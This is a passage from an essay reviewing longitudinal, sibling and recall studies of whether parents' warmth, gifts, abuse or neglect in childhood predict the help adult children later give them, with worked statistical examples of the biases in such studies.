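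An adolescent whose family life was one standard deviation better than average had a better family life than about five in six adolescents. If the scores follow a bell curve, the coefficients imply that she would on average be at about the 60th percentile for closeness to her mother and the 53rd for contact and help. Family relations in adolescence accounted for 6.7 percent of the variation in closeness to mothers and 0.6 percent of the variation in contact and help. Living away from home mattered far more for contact and help with mothers, with a coefficient of −0.31.

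The Dunedin study also offers a partial test of whether an easy temperament explains the association. Belsky and colleagues added to their model the results of a personality questionnaire participants took at 18, along with any history of mental disorder and circumstances such as marriage and employment. The coefficient for closeness to mothers fell from 0.26 to 0.20. The coefficients for contact and help barely changed, ending at 0.10 for both parents. So these personality traits don't account for the small association with help. Other inherited traits could still play a part, and parents may have influenced their children's personalities by 18.

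The Dunedin researchers had measured parenting and family climate from the preschool years onwards. In an earlier analysis of these data, which Belsky and colleagues summarise, the measures from early adolescence provided nearly all the power to predict the relationship at 26. The first years may still matter. Good care at three may lead to a good relationship at 13, and the later measure would then already contain its effect. It may also be harder to measure what matters to three-year-olds, because they can't fill in a questionnaire.

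The bigger problem is that the outcome is a poor measure of support for aging parents. The mothers were 52 on average and the fathers 54, about 25 years younger than the parents in the Swedish care survey. The score for help also combined what the young adults gave with what they received, so a 26-year-old could raise it by borrowing money from his mother as well as by repairing her roof. Participants with a history of mental disorder had more contact with their mothers and exchanged more help with them, probably because many of those mothers were looking after them.

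*The Long-Term Impact of Family Experiences in Adolescence on Mother–Child Relationships* (Berger and Jammal-Abboud, 2025) uses West German data from 1,179 people surveyed at about age 15 and again at about 35. The outcome was how often the adult child did chores or errands for the mother or provided care for her. Forty-three percent were doing so at least once a week by about age 35.

Closeness to the mother at 15 had no direct link with this help. It predicted closeness at 35, with a coefficient of 0.18 for daughters and 0.13 for sons. Closeness at 35 then went with more help, partly because close children saw their mothers more often. The size of the whole chain follows from multiplying its links:

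- For daughters, closeness at 35 had a coefficient of 0.15 for help directly and 0.18 by way of more frequent contact, or 0.33 together. The chain from adolescence is then 0.18 × 0.33, or about 0.06.
- For sons, the two routes add up to 0.27, and the chain is 0.13 × 0.27, or about 0.04.

These are about as small as the Dunedin coefficients for contact and help, even though the outcome measure is better. The corresponding figure for living nearby, again with both routes added, is more than 0.5. Conflict at 15 led to less help through a similar chain, and the effect was similarly small. This differs slightly from Parrott and Bengtson's finding that earlier conflict had no effect, but an association this weak would be easy to miss among 680 pairs.

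The link between closeness and help at 35 is less certain than the others, because the survey measured both at the same time and the helping could have produced the closeness. Lin and Hammersmith (2024), in *Mother-Child Closeness and Adult Children's Time and Financial Assistance*, avoided this problem with American data. The children reported their closeness to their mothers in four waves, from adolescence to young adulthood. Later, when the children had reached midlife, the mothers reported what help they got. Because different people reported closeness and help, a cheerful respondent couldn't create the association by answering both sets of questions positively.

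Among 934 daughters and 899 sons, closeness to parents in young adulthood predicted how much time the children later gave them. Closeness in adolescence had no direct link with gifts of time or money, only an indirect one through the relationship in the years between.

Early care can affect later support even when there is no direct link between them. For example, a mother's kindness to her teenage daughter might make them friends at 30, and that friendship might lead the daughter to drive her to hospital at 50. The kindness would then have caused the lifts, although it would predict nothing further about them once a researcher knew about the friendship. In practice, the lack of a direct link means that a mother who got on badly with her son at 15 but well with him at 30 can expect about as much help as if they had always got on. If they were close early on but grew apart, she can expect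 little.

It is not yet clear whether the influence of adolescence grows or shrinks as parents age. Berger and Jammal-Abboud cite earlier studies in which it was strongest just after adolescence, and the current circumstances of both generations mattered more later. If so, the small coefficients at 26 and 35 would be even smaller when the mother is 80. The insurance model implies that the influence grows, and the 2002 result for affection and ill health suggests the same. The surviving Dunedin mothers would now be about 80, so researchers could test this by questioning their children again and using the records from childhood.

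### Who stays in the sample

Long studies lose participants, and the losses may not be random. The Dunedin study lost exceptionally few, and its researchers saw 980 of the 1,019 surviving members, or 96 percent, at age 26. The German study began with 2,030 adolescents, and the analysis of mothers used 58 percent of that number. Poorer people, those without German citizenship and those with divorced parents were somewhat under-represented by the end. In the Californian follow-up, the 470 children contributed 1,324 observations, an average of fewer than three each out of a possible five. Some observations must be missing because mothers died.

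Dropout can make the link between childhood warmth and later help look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose that 100 adults had warm childhoods and 100 had cold ones, and that 40 of the first group and 30 of the second help their parents. If 20 people with cold childhoods who never help drop out, researchers will see 30 helpers out of 80, or 37.5 percent, and the gap will shrink from 10 percentage points to 2.5. This kind of dropout seems likely, since someone who has broken with her parents may not want to discuss them every few years. But carers are busy and may drop out too. If 10 of the 30 helpers with cold childhoods dropped out instead, the gap would grow to about 18 points.

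Studies of support in old age also leave out parents who died earlier, such as a mother who died at 60. If poverty or illness shortened her life, the same hardship may have affected how she brought up her children.

The samples that go back furthest come from narrow populations. Both main analyses of reciprocity in the Californian study concern baby boomers. About 7 percent of the Dunedin participants identified as Māori or Polynesian, and most of the rest had European ancestry. Belsky and colleagues argue that New Zealand is similar enough to the United States for the results to apply there too. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the results apply in countries where old people have no pension and depend on their children for food.

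Even within the United States, people expect different kinds of return from their children. Fyrand describes a study by Becker, Beyene and colleagues (2003), who interviewed 270 people over 50 from four ethnic groups up to five times over five years. Where parents held traditional values and their children didn't show them deference, communication broke down. Those parents saw respect as part of what a child owed, and a survey that counts rides and loans would not have recorded whether they received it.

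## Comparisons between siblings and within one person over time

Researchers who follow families for years can still mistake a general habit of helping for repayment, because in some families both generations give a lot and in others neither does. Here is an invented example with three daughters, in hours of help a month:

| The daughter's family | Received in 2010 | Gave in 2012 | Received in 2012 | Gave in 2014 |
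| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps to itself | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Shares everything | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Daughters who received more hours on average also gave more on average, by 40 minutes for each extra hour received. But every daughter received two more hours in 2012 than in 2010, and none gave more afterwards. A researcher would therefore see repayment only when comparing the daughters with each other, not when comparing each daughter with herself over time.

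Comparing siblings also controls for family habits. Suppose a mother gave one son $5,000 and the other nothing, and the first son now drives her to the doctor more often. The family's general habit of helping can't explain the difference, because both sons grew up with it.

### Gifts to one child

*Selection of Children to Provide Care* (Henretta, Hill and colleagues, 1997) used this design with the oldest participants in the Health and Retirement Study, who were born before 1924. Children who had received money from an unmarried parent in the past were more likely than their siblings to give that parent basic personal care. The coefficient for past gifts was 80 percent as large as the one for gender. Coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms of odds ratios, so if being a daughter doubled the odds of helping, a past gift would multiply them by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

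A later analysis of the same survey, *Why do families differ from each other?* (Henretta and Soldo, 2007), did not find this. It followed 2,486 unmarried mothers and their 7,640 children over four waves. Children who had received $5,000 or more in the ten years before 1993 were no more likely to help. The odds ratio was about 0.88, with a margin of error from about 0.63 to 1.23, so the study would probably have detected an odds ratio as large as 1.7.

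The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Henretta and Soldo counted help with shopping, cooking, medicines and money as well as personal care, and they left out fathers. Their model also combined differences between siblings with differences between families. Mothers who can afford large gifts can often afford paid help too, which would lower the estimate, although the researchers accounted for the mother's wealth. They also suggest that children may already have repaid the gifts in other ways.

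Leopold and Raab compared only siblings in *The temporal structure of intergenerational exchange* (2013), using data on 1,010 frail parents from the same survey. Earlier gifts predicted only help with everyday tasks, while current gifts predicted only hands-on care. This is hard to reconcile with the 1997 result, in which past gifts predicted personal care. Two of the three analyses of this survey therefore found a link between past gifts and help, but for different kinds of help. Leopold and Raab suggest that children may try to even out with their siblings what each has received from the parent and given back. A son whose parents paid the deposit on his house might feel that it's his turn to help, even if he would have felt no debt as an only child.

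Parents' current gifts may be payment for care rather than a reason for it. Leopold and Raab (2010), in *Intergenerational exchange of time and money*, examined 8,816 parent–child pairs from a European survey and found that parents gave money to the children who helped them. The pattern was clearest when parents were highly dependent, got intense support and could afford to pay. The published version, *Short‐term reciprocity in late parent‐child relationships* (2011), covered 12 countries. Hämäläinen and colleagues point out that its results could equally mean that children helped because they had received money, since the survey recorded help and money at the same time.

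Looking at past gifts only partly solves this problem. A mother may have started paying her daughter for help five years before the interview, or she may better remember gifts to the daughter who now bathes her than gifts to the son who moved away. These gifts also weren't part of childhood care. The parents were about 70 or older in 1993, so most children who received money in the previous ten years must have been well into adulthood.

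### Which child becomes the caregiver

Emotional closeness may matter more than money. *Millennials and Their Parents*, a review, cites research in which ageing parents were more likely to get care from a child who shared their values and had been close to them. But closeness often comes with other things that make care more likely. *The Translation of Intergenerational Care Potential Into Care Receipt of Older Parents* groups children by a combination of emotional closeness, distance, contact and support. These groups may predict well who will provide care, but they can't show how much closeness contributes by itself. Von Saenger and colleagues, citing work by the American researchers Pillemer and Suitor, note that living nearby is particularly important for regular and demanding care. A mother may therefore depend on a daughter who lives nearby, even if she feels closest to a son in another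 city.

Stepniak, Suitor and Gilligan (2023), in *Differential Effects of Adult Children's Health Problems on Primary and Secondary Caregiving*, studied 156 mothers aged 75 to 85 and their 586 children. Children with serious health problems were as likely as their healthy siblings to be caregivers. This could mean that attachment or duty outweighs the burden of giving care while ill, but ill children may also be more likely to be out of work and so have more time.

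Whether adult children help a parent also depends on their siblings. In Henretta and Soldo's model, a married son with a frail mother had about an 11 percent chance of helping if he was an only child, but only 2 percent if he had sisters and no brothers. These figures are for a mother in her early eighties who rates her health as good. Sons with sisters may care just as much about their mothers but expect their sisters to do the work.

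This makes sibling comparisons a misleading guide to how much help a parent gets. Suppose a mother needs four lifts a month. If she treated her son and daughter alike, each might drive her twice. If she favoured her daughter, the daughter might drive her all four times and the son not at all. The siblings would then differ by four lifts, but their mother would get four lifts either way. To find out whether favouring a child brings more help overall, a researcher has to add up the help from all the children in each family and compare the totals between families.

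Siblings may also take turns helping their parents, so researchers who survey them in only one year may wrongly count a sibling who helps in other years as unhelpful. Friedman (2024), who studied 1,523 Wisconsin families, notes that few surveys include questions for siblings about each other, which makes it hard to tell whether they coordinate.

### Why some families give more care

Henretta and Soldo also asked how much children from the same family resemble one another. In their model, 40 percent of the lasting variation in children's tendency to help was between families and 60 percent was between siblings. Accounting for the mother's age, health and wealth reduced the share between families to 27 percent, and also accounting for differences among the children, such as sex and marital status, reduced it to 23 percent. The published version, *Why Do Families Differ?* (2011), used 16,719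 observations of 5,607 mother–child pairs and concluded that the mother's characteristics and the family's make-up and history together explain about half of the differences between families.

If a warm home makes all its children more helpful, the effect should appear in these differences between families. Among mothers who were already frail, families accounted for only 17 percent of the lasting variation at first, and 7 percent after the same adjustments. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a shared upbringing can't be a major reason why some children help frail mothers and others don't.

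However, the model assumes that siblings don't bargain over who helps. If one daughter takes over and her equally devoted brothers stand back, a warm mother's children will behave very differently from one another, and the model will attribute the variation to the children instead of the family. The 7 percent could therefore understate how much siblings have in common.

If relatives had helped the mother's family through financial difficulties before she was 16, the odds that her own child now helped her were 1.7 times as high. For a married daughter without siblings, the predicted chance of helping rises from 5.8 to 9.5 percent. Henretta and Soldo interpret this as a family culture of helping that lasts across generations. Their interviewers asked about the past before asking who was helping now, which should have limited the influence of current help on answers about the past. But the families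 that received help had also been in financial difficulty, and that hardship may have affected the mother in other ways. Having lived with a grandparent in childhood, which might also be a sign of a close family, made no clear difference.

The same data offer little support for Cox and Stark's demonstration effect, the idea that people help their parents to set an example for their own children. If that were the reason, people with children should help their parents more than people without, but they didn't. Among the children of frail mothers, those who were parents themselves had odds of helping about a third lower than those who weren't. But parents may have less time to spare, which could hide a wish to set an example.

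### The same person at different times

The German Family Panel, known as Pairfam, asked adults every two years what they gave their parents and what their parents gave them. In a 2018 working paper, Hämäläinen and colleagues analysed 9,341 observations of 4,133 people born in 1971–73 or 1981–83, using four waves from 2009 to 2016. Each observation links how often someone received support from their parents in one wave to how often they gave their parents support in the next, both on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (very often).

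The researchers looked at emotional support, practical help, money and childcare from parents, and at emotional support, practical help, money and personal care given to them. They analysed mothers and fathers, and sons and daughters, separately. This gives 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, possible associations. The results in the working paper add up as follows:

| Comparison | More received, more given later | More received, less given later | No clear association |
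| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between people | 46 | 0 | 18 |
| Within each person | 3 | 7 | 54 |

The published article, *Short-term reciprocity between adult children and parents* (Hämäläinen, Tanskanen and colleagues, 2020), reports the same pattern. Hämäläinen and Arpino give the same counts of 3 and 7 when they summarize it.

All three positive results within persons concern money given to parents. Sons gave money to a parent, whether mother or father, more often after that parent had given them more emotional support than usual. Daughters gave their fathers money more often after getting more practical help from them. The effects were small, and 64 tests at the 5 percent threshold would produce about 1.6 false positives in each direction, so these three results are weak evidence of repayment.

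A lack of data doesn't explain why the other associations disappeared. Daughters who got practical help from their mothers one step more often than other daughters did also gave practical help 0.15 steps more often. When the same daughter got help one step more often than her own average, she later gave help 0.02 steps less often, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.02. Even the top of that range is far below 0.15.

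Four of the seven negative results concern emotional support. Both sons and daughters gave a parent less of it than usual after getting more than usual from that parent. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest that adult children who still need support may not yet be able to return it. For example, a woman going through a divorce may talk to her mother every evening about her own worries and have little energy left for her mother's.

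The method could also produce some of this by itself. Suppose a mother and daughter have an ordinary relationship except in 2011, when they confide in each other a lot. The daughter has an ordinary score for support received in 2009, followed by a high score for support given in 2011. She also has a high score for support received in 2011, followed by an ordinary score for support given in 2013. So in her record, receiving more is followed by giving less, although neither caused the other. This distortion is worst when there are few observations per person, and here the average was just over two. It could also hide a small amount of real repayment.

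The parents' age is a more serious limitation. The mothers were 60 on average, and most children gave them little or no personal care. Under the insurance model, children of healthy parents wouldn't be repaying much yet. Hämäläinen and Arpino accept that children may repay help when their parents are older and needier. The Pairfam results therefore count against a quick exchange of favours between adults, but provide little evidence about the support children give a mother who is 85.

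### Reaching back to childhood

The Pairfam results are even less informative about early care, because a within-person comparison removes everything that stays fixed about a person, including their childhood. If a father read to his son every night and this made the son someone who phones him every week, the effect would be part of the son's stable average and so part of the differences between people, which the method sets aside. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest that family values may account for these differences, but how parents treated their children when they were small could also account for some of them.

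Sibling comparisons can test the effect of early treatment only when a parent treated the siblings differently. For example, one mother might be warm to both her children, who later help her, while another is cold to both of hers, who do not. Warmth might explain the whole difference between the families, but a sibling comparison would not detect its effect because each mother treated her children alike.

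Stepchildren in Henretta and Soldo's data come closest to a group that received different early care from others in the same family. Their odds of helping were about one-twentieth those of biological children. Many may have spent little or none of their childhood with the stepmother. But they may also feel less duty towards her and may have their own mother to look after, so early care is only one possible explanation for the gap.

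Even with good records of how a mother treated each of her children at six, comparing them would have two weaknesses. She may have been warmer to the easier child, who might have become the more helpful adult anyway. Favouritism could also affect later support. A daughter who got less affection than her brother might stay away because of the unfairness, even if she would have visited often had both received the same modest amount. The gap in support between the siblings would then include the effect of favouritism as well as that of affection.

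## Surveys that ask adults to remember their childhood

Researchers can measure early treatment more directly with a survey than with within-person or sibling comparisons, by asking adults how their parents treated them as children and then counting who helps their parents now. But the adults are answering from memory, and their current relationship with a parent may affect how they describe that parent's earlier behavior.

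Cohen and colleagues used the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), whose interviewers go back to the same people about every two years. The analysis covered 1,554 people with a mother in fair or poor health and 478 with a father in fair or poor health, from 16 European countries and Israel. In 2017 interviewers had asked them three questions about each parent:

- How would they rate their childhood relationship with the parent? (five answers, from poor to excellent)
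- How well did the parent understand their problems and worries? (four answers, from not at all to very well)
- How often did the parent push, grab, shove, slap or hit them, or throw something at them? (four answers, from never to often)

The respondents were in their mid to late fifties on average, so most were describing things that had happened about 40 or more years earlier. Interviewers asked about the current relationship in 2015 and about help in 2019 and 2020. The researchers recorded only whether someone had helped at all in the past year, so a son who drove his mother to the dentist once counted the same as a daughter who bathed her every morning.

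### Understanding mothers and violent fathers

The table gives the odds ratios for a one-step difference in the answer to each question. They come from the full model, which also adjusts for the child's sex, age, health, money, partner, distance from the parent, region and social network. An asterisk marks a result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

| What the adult child reported | Help to a mother | Help to a father |
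| --- | --- | --- |
| Better relationship in childhood | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Parent understood problems better | 1.31* | 1.02 |
| Parent was violent more often | 0.97 | 0.74* |
| Parent is a confidant now | 1.40* | 1.24 |

The overall rating of the relationship seems not to matter, partly because it is so similar to the question about feeling understood. People who felt understood also tended to rate the relationship highly, but the model estimates the effect of feeling understood by comparing people who gave the same overall rating, which is a rather odd comparison. If a daughter's answers to both questions are one step better, her odds of helping her mother are about 1.19 times as high (1.31 × 0.91). That is probably a fairer estimate for a generally better childhood than 1.31.

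Childhood and present relationships together added little to the prediction of who helped. Cohen and colleagues measured this with a pseudo R-squared, which is 0 if the predictors don't improve the model and rises towards 1 as they predict better. For mothers, it rose from 0.094 to 0.106 when the researchers added both relationships to a model of the child's own circumstances. They also calculated how much each predictor improved the model on average, in combination with the others. For mothers, distance, sex and money accounted for about half of the total improvement, having the mother as a confidant for about 7 percent, and her understanding in childhood for about 4 percent. For fathers, distance and money accounted for about 65 percent and violence for about 5 percent.

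The result for fathers' violence is less certain than the one for mothers' understanding. It was borderline until the researchers added the size of the child's social network to the model, and the relationship questions as a group didn't clearly improve the model for fathers. The sample of fathers was also less than a third as large as the sample of mothers. If the association is real, going from "never" to "often" would multiply the odds of helping by 0.74³, or about 0.41, which would lower an assumed 40 percent chance of helping to about 21 percent.

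*Early-Life Parent–Child Relationships and Adult Children's Support of Unpartnered Parents* (Lin and Wu, 2019) found much the same pattern in the United States, and two surveys on different continents are unlikely to produce it by chance. The paper used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running household survey. Adults described their relationships with their parents before they were 17, and reported how much time and money they gave their parents in 2013. Those who remembered being close to their mothers gave them more time. Remembered closeness to fathers had no link with time or money, but adults who remembered violence from their fathers gave them less time.

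Cohen and colleagues note that old men usually rely on their wives for care. A father's wife might do so much that it hardly matters how his children feel about him, which would hide any benefit of having been an understanding father. Lin and Wu's American study helps to rule out this explanation, because it included only parents without a partner and closeness still made no clear difference for fathers.

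It is less clear why violence should matter only for fathers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the early bond with a mother is stronger and lasts despite her violence. About as many respondents remembered violence from mothers as from fathers (18 percent and 17 percent said it happened sometimes or often), so how common it was doesn't explain the difference. But fathers may have hit harder, and the question didn't distinguish slaps from beatings. The researchers also analysed mothers and fathers separately, and a clear association for fathers but not for mothers doesn't establish that the two associations differ.

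### China and smaller studies

Most surveys of this kind come from Europe and North America, where pensions and public services give many old people an alternative to relying on their children. *Childhood Adversities and Caregiving for Older Parents* (Hu, Bai and Wang, 2024) analysed four waves of a Chinese survey with 20,047 participants. Each childhood adversity was associated with 8 percent lower odds of caring for an older parent. Four adversities would multiply the odds by 0.92⁴, or about 0.72, which is close to the figure for a one-step increase in fathers' violence in SHARE.

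A count of adversities does not measure how kind the parents were, however. Hardship in childhood may leave people with worse health and less money, and so less able to care for anyone. *Adverse Childhood Experiences Promote Increased and Selective Caregiving in Adulthood* found that people with more kinds of adversity were more likely to give regular care to somebody, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for the people it covers. Among those who gave care, though, people with more adversity were more likely to be looking after a spouse, child, sibling or friend than a parent.

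This could mean that people who had hard childhoods are willing to care but avoid their parents, but it doesn't show that fewer of them care for a parent. Suppose 20 of 100 people with easy childhoods are carers and 40 percent of them look after a parent, while 25 of 100 people with hard childhoods are carers and 32 percent of them look after a parent. Both groups then contain 8 people who look after a parent. The adversities also included living with someone who drank heavily or was mentally ill. If that person was a parent who died early, the child may have had no parent left to care for.

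In *AS YOU SOW, SO SHALL YOU REAP*, Ali and Rohner (2022) surveyed a much smaller sample, 41 adults, about parental rejection itself. Those who remembered their parents as rejecting reported fewer positive caregiving behaviours, less time spent with their parents and less concern for them. This is weak evidence. With 41 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, and the true value could then be anywhere from about 0 to 0.56. Also, someone angry with her father while filling in the questionnaire may give more negative answers about both the past and the present.

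### Closeness now as the link

Early treatment could affect help because it affects how close parent and child are today. Closeness would then be a mediator, meaning a step on the way from a cause to its effect. The possible paths look like this:

- Through closeness: rejection in childhood → less closeness now → less help now
- Direct: rejection in childhood → less help now, even if parent and child have become close

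Two early American studies support the first path: *The effects of early family relationships on contemporary relationships and assistance patterns* (Whitbeck, Simons and Conger, 1991) and *Early family relationships, intergenerational solidarity, and support provided to parents by their adult children* (Whitbeck, Hoyt and Huck, 1994). Adults who remembered a rejecting parent felt less close to that parent, and this lack of closeness explained the effect of rejection on the help they gave.

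A simple way to test for mediation is to compare people who are equally close to their parents now. Here is an invented example with 400 adults:

| | Remembers an accepting mother | Remembers a rejecting mother |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to her now | 80 of 160 help (50%) | 20 of 40 help (50%) |
| Not close to her now | 35 of 100 help (35%) | 35 of 100 help (35%) |
| Everyone | 115 of 260 help (44%) | 55 of 140 help (39%) |

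People who remember being accepted by their parents help more overall, but within each of the first two rows they help no more than others do. A researcher would normally conclude that early acceptance affects later help only through closeness.

However, the same table would appear if childhood had no effect at all:

- Memory error: closeness now → kinder memory of childhood, and closeness now → more help now

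If present feelings bias memory, people who get on with their mothers remember them more kindly and also help them more. Those who are equally close would again help equally often, whatever they remember. The finding that present closeness accounts for the effect of remembered rejection therefore fits biased memory as well as it fits a lasting effect of childhood. No analysis of these 400 answers can distinguish the two explanations, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

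Answers given in childhood can separate the two, because how close someone feels to her mother at 35 can't change what she wrote at 15. Berger and Jammal-Abboud had such answers from German adolescents. One question, much like the one in SHARE, was whether their parents always understood their problems and supported them emotionally. (The wording often referred to both parents, but 94 percent of the adolescents said they were mainly thinking of their mother.) As in Lin and Hammersmith's American data, closeness in adolescence was linked to later help only through closeness in adulthood. So mediation does happen, but the German effects were small.

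In SHARE, by contrast, a mother's remembered understanding still predicted help when the researchers held constant whether she was a confidant. Lin and Wu also found a direct association between remembered early closeness and time given to mothers. Perhaps early understanding matters more when the mother is old and ill, as the insurance model predicts. The German mothers' children were only 35, so most of the mothers were probably still fairly healthy.

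Another possible explanation is that the SHARE researchers measured present closeness only roughly. They counted respondents as close to their mother if they named her among the people with whom they most often discussed important things, and only 27 percent did. A woman who adores her mother but discusses important things with her husband instead would count as not close. Some of the influence of present closeness could therefore appear as an effect of remembering being understood as a child.

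Factors other than closeness may also mediate the link between early care and later support. Lin and Wu found that violence from mothers was linked to the time their children later gave them only through the children's marital status. This kind of path could even lead to more help. For example, if people whose mothers hit them are less likely to marry, and unmarried children have more free time, a violent mother might get more visits without her children feeling any more goodwill toward her.

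### How accurate the memories are

Memories of maltreatment match records poorly, and how poorly depends on the type of maltreatment. In the studies that Baldwin and colleagues pooled, 38 percent of people with a record of physical abuse later reported it, compared with 37 percent for emotional abuse and 23 percent for neglect. When adults call a parent cold, they mean something closer to emotional abuse or neglect than to physical abuse. Participants in these studies were about 31 on average, so they were recalling a much more recent childhood than the SHARE respondents were.

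Random errors in people's answers could make an effect of childhood look much smaller than it is. If only half of the variation in answers about a mother's understanding reflects how she really behaved, and the rest is random, the logarithm of the odds ratio would shrink by roughly half. An observed odds ratio of 1.31 would then come from a true one of about 1.31², or 1.72. But if the errors depend on how people feel about their mothers today, the true odds ratio could be 1, meaning no effect.

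The way researchers ask makes a difference. Nivison and colleagues found better agreement using long interviews, in which coders judged what people described, regardless of whether they called it abuse. They note that an adult may call a parent loving and then tell stories that suggest the opposite. SHARE's questions about understanding and the overall relationship call for a general judgment of this kind, while its question about violence is about events. The higher agreement may not carry over to older adults, though, because the 162 participants were interviewed at ages 19 and 26.

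Experiments have changed how much love adults remember feeling for their mothers, which shows that present feelings can alter such judgements. *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions* describes the usual explanation, that people fill in a fading memory with what they think now. As the title suggests, even questions that aren't leading can prompt this. If a survey asked about a mother's recent behaviour immediately before asking about childhood, the first question might therefore influence the second answer. SHARE is less open to this problem because it asked about confidants and childhood in different years.

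The SHARE results count somewhat against the idea that the whole association comes from people projecting their current feelings onto the past. If it did, the overall rating of the relationship should reflect those feelings, and so predict help, at least as strongly as the question about understanding. But before any adjustment, the odds ratio for help to a mother was 1.21 for understanding and 1.10 for the overall rating, which was too weak to be clearly different from chance. The word "understand" may, however, bring recent conversations to mind more than a general rating does.

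In a study of dementia caregiving, *Early Parent–Child Relationships, Burden, and Support Among Adult Children*, Wood, Chow and colleagues (2024) questioned 144 adult children of parents with early-stage dementia. Those who remembered more caring and less overprotective parents also felt more supported by them now. Either the parents had stayed the same, or the present relationship had affected how the children remembered the past. Their memories had no clear link with how burdened they felt, which is some evidence against the idea that the strain of caring makes people remember colder childhoods.

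In *Filial Caregiving and Chinese Adults' Depressive Symptoms*, Qin, Kong and Moorman studied adults in China aged 45 and above, of whom 4,781 had a living mother and 2,710 a living father. Overall, those who spent more time caring for a parent were not clearly more or less depressed. This gives little support to the idea that caring for a parent might also make adults remember their childhood more negatively by making them depressed.

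### Asking before the help begins

In SHARE, people answered the questions about childhood two or three years before the questions about help, so nothing that happened while caring for a parent in 2019 could have altered their answers about childhood. But a daughter who helped her mother in 2019 may well have been helping her in 2017 too, and the researchers didn't exclude people who were already helping. If she had been driving her mother to hospital since 2014, that experience could still have affected how she remembered her childhood.

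Limiting the sample to people who had not yet started giving care would solve that problem, but it would not account for a friendship that began in adulthood. Suppose a woman had a distant mother as a child but became close to her at 30, when she had her first baby. At 55 she remembers her mother as always having been understanding, and at 58 she starts to care for her. The friendship produced both the memory and the care, even though she reported the memory first. The researcher would need to measure how close they were when she answered the question about childhood, using more than a list of confidants.

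Existing data allow a partial test of whether caring for a parent changes memories of childhood. The Chinese survey that Qin and colleagues used asked people in 2014 about their early lives, and the researchers also had data from 2011, 2013 and 2018. A new study could compare people who were already caring for a parent before 2014 with people who started afterwards. If caring makes people remember their childhood as warmer, the first group should remember warmer parents than the second. The two groups would have to be similar in age and in their parents' health, since people whose parents fell ill earlier may differ in other ways.

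A better design would ask the same people about their childhood twice, once before a parent needs help and again after the parent has needed it for several years. Researchers could then check whether carers' memories had changed more than other people's, and use the first answers to predict who became a carer. Those answers might still be inaccurate, but caring could not have influenced them because it had not yet begun.

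## Adults whose parents abused or neglected them

Some adults help parents who abused or neglected them, so adult children do not simply give back what they received. Kong, Kunze and colleagues (2021) reviewed 14 studies in *Caregiving for Parents Who Harmed You* and cite estimates that 9.4 to 26 percent of people caring for a parent remember abuse or neglect by that parent.

These percentages don't show whether abuse makes children less likely to help. Suppose a fifth of carers remember abuse. If a fifth of all adults with a living parent also remember it, abused children become carers as often as anyone else. If two fifths do, abused children are less than half as likely as others to become carers.

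Counting helpers also leaves out how they treat their parents and how helping affects them. A man who drives his father to dialysis three times a week counts as a helper even if he never speaks on the way and can't sleep the night before. Abuse could affect either of these, or whether he helps at all.

### Hours of help

*History of Childhood Abuse and Intergenerational Support to Mothers in Adulthood* (Kong and Moorman, 2016) used data from the national survey Midlife in the United States (MIDUS). The survey asked about help to "parents", so the researchers kept only the 887 people whose mother was alive and whose father was dead. They were 52 on average, and their mothers were 79. They reported how many hours a month they spent comforting, listening to or advising their mother, and how many hours they spent on unpaid practical help such as housework and lifts.

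People who reported more abuse by their mother gave her slightly less emotional support. An increase of one standard deviation in abuse was associated with a decrease of 0.12 standard deviations in support. The researchers sorted hours of support into six bands, and this difference is less than a fifth of a band. For practical help, the coefficient was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

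Kong and Moorman conclude that past abuse is mainly a barrier to emotional engagement. That may be right, but their estimate for practical help is imprecise, with a standard error that puts the true coefficient anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.1. Abuse could therefore reduce practical help as much as it reduces emotional support. They also had no measure of how much help the mothers needed. If abusive mothers tend to be in worse health, their greater need could hide some of their children's reluctance to help.

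MIDUS also allows a rough comparison between carers and other adults. Kong, Martire and colleagues (2020), in *Different Types of Childhood Experience With Mothers and Caregiving Outcomes in Adulthood*, studied 371 people who had given their mother personal care for at least a month in the past year. These people had answered the same questions about abuse as the 887 adults in the other study. The table shows how many in each sample said that their mother did these things "sometimes" or "often", counting anyone who skipped a question as not reporting abuse:

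| Mother's behaviour in childhood | 887 adults with a living mother | 371 carers of mothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insults, threats, refusing to talk | 21% | 23% |
| Pushing, grabbing, slapping | 15% | 17% |
| Kicking, beating, choking, burning | 6% | 8% |

Abuse was slightly more common among the carers than in the other group, though the differences could be due to chance. If abuse kept many people from caring for their mothers, it should have been rarer among the carers. The two samples are not well matched, since 72 percent of the carers were women, compared with 56 percent of the other group, and some people probably belong to both. Still, a strong tendency for abused children to refuse personal care would probably have been visible here.

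However, the survey defines abuse broadly, so a mother who sometimes insulted her son or sulked counts as abusive. *Effect of Caring for an Abusive Parent on Mental Health* (Kong, 2017) suggests that this breadth may explain why as many as 26 percent of its carers were looking after a parent who had abused them. Only the last row of the table concerns severe violence, and it is based on 49 people in one sample and 30 in the other.

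Abusive parents may also have done a lot for their children. Of the 371 carers, 16 percent belonged to a group who typically remembered a mother who hit and insulted them but also made an effort to watch over them and bring them up well. A child could feel indebted for that effort. The fact that some adults help parents who abused them is therefore weaker evidence against reciprocity than it first seems.

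Other results suggest that adults who were abused as children do withdraw somewhat from their families. *The Role of Current Family Relationships in Associations Between Childhood Abuse* (Kong, Moorman and colleagues, 2019) used three waves of data on 3,487 MIDUS participants. Those who remembered more abuse had less contact with their families and gave them fewer hours of practical help. But those hours included help to parents, in-laws, children and grandchildren, so the result doesn't show whether participants gave less help to their parents in particular.

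Neglect may reduce help more than abuse does. Kong, Kunze and colleagues summarise an analysis of 1,696 Wisconsin adults aged about 65. Those whose mothers had neglected them felt less close to their mothers and exchanged less support with them, though that measure also counts support the mothers gave.

It is unclear from these findings whether adults give less help to fathers who abused or neglected them. Kong and Moorman left fathers out because too few participants had only a father alive. In the European survey of remembered childhood, violence predicted less help for fathers but not for mothers.

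### How they treat the mothers they still see

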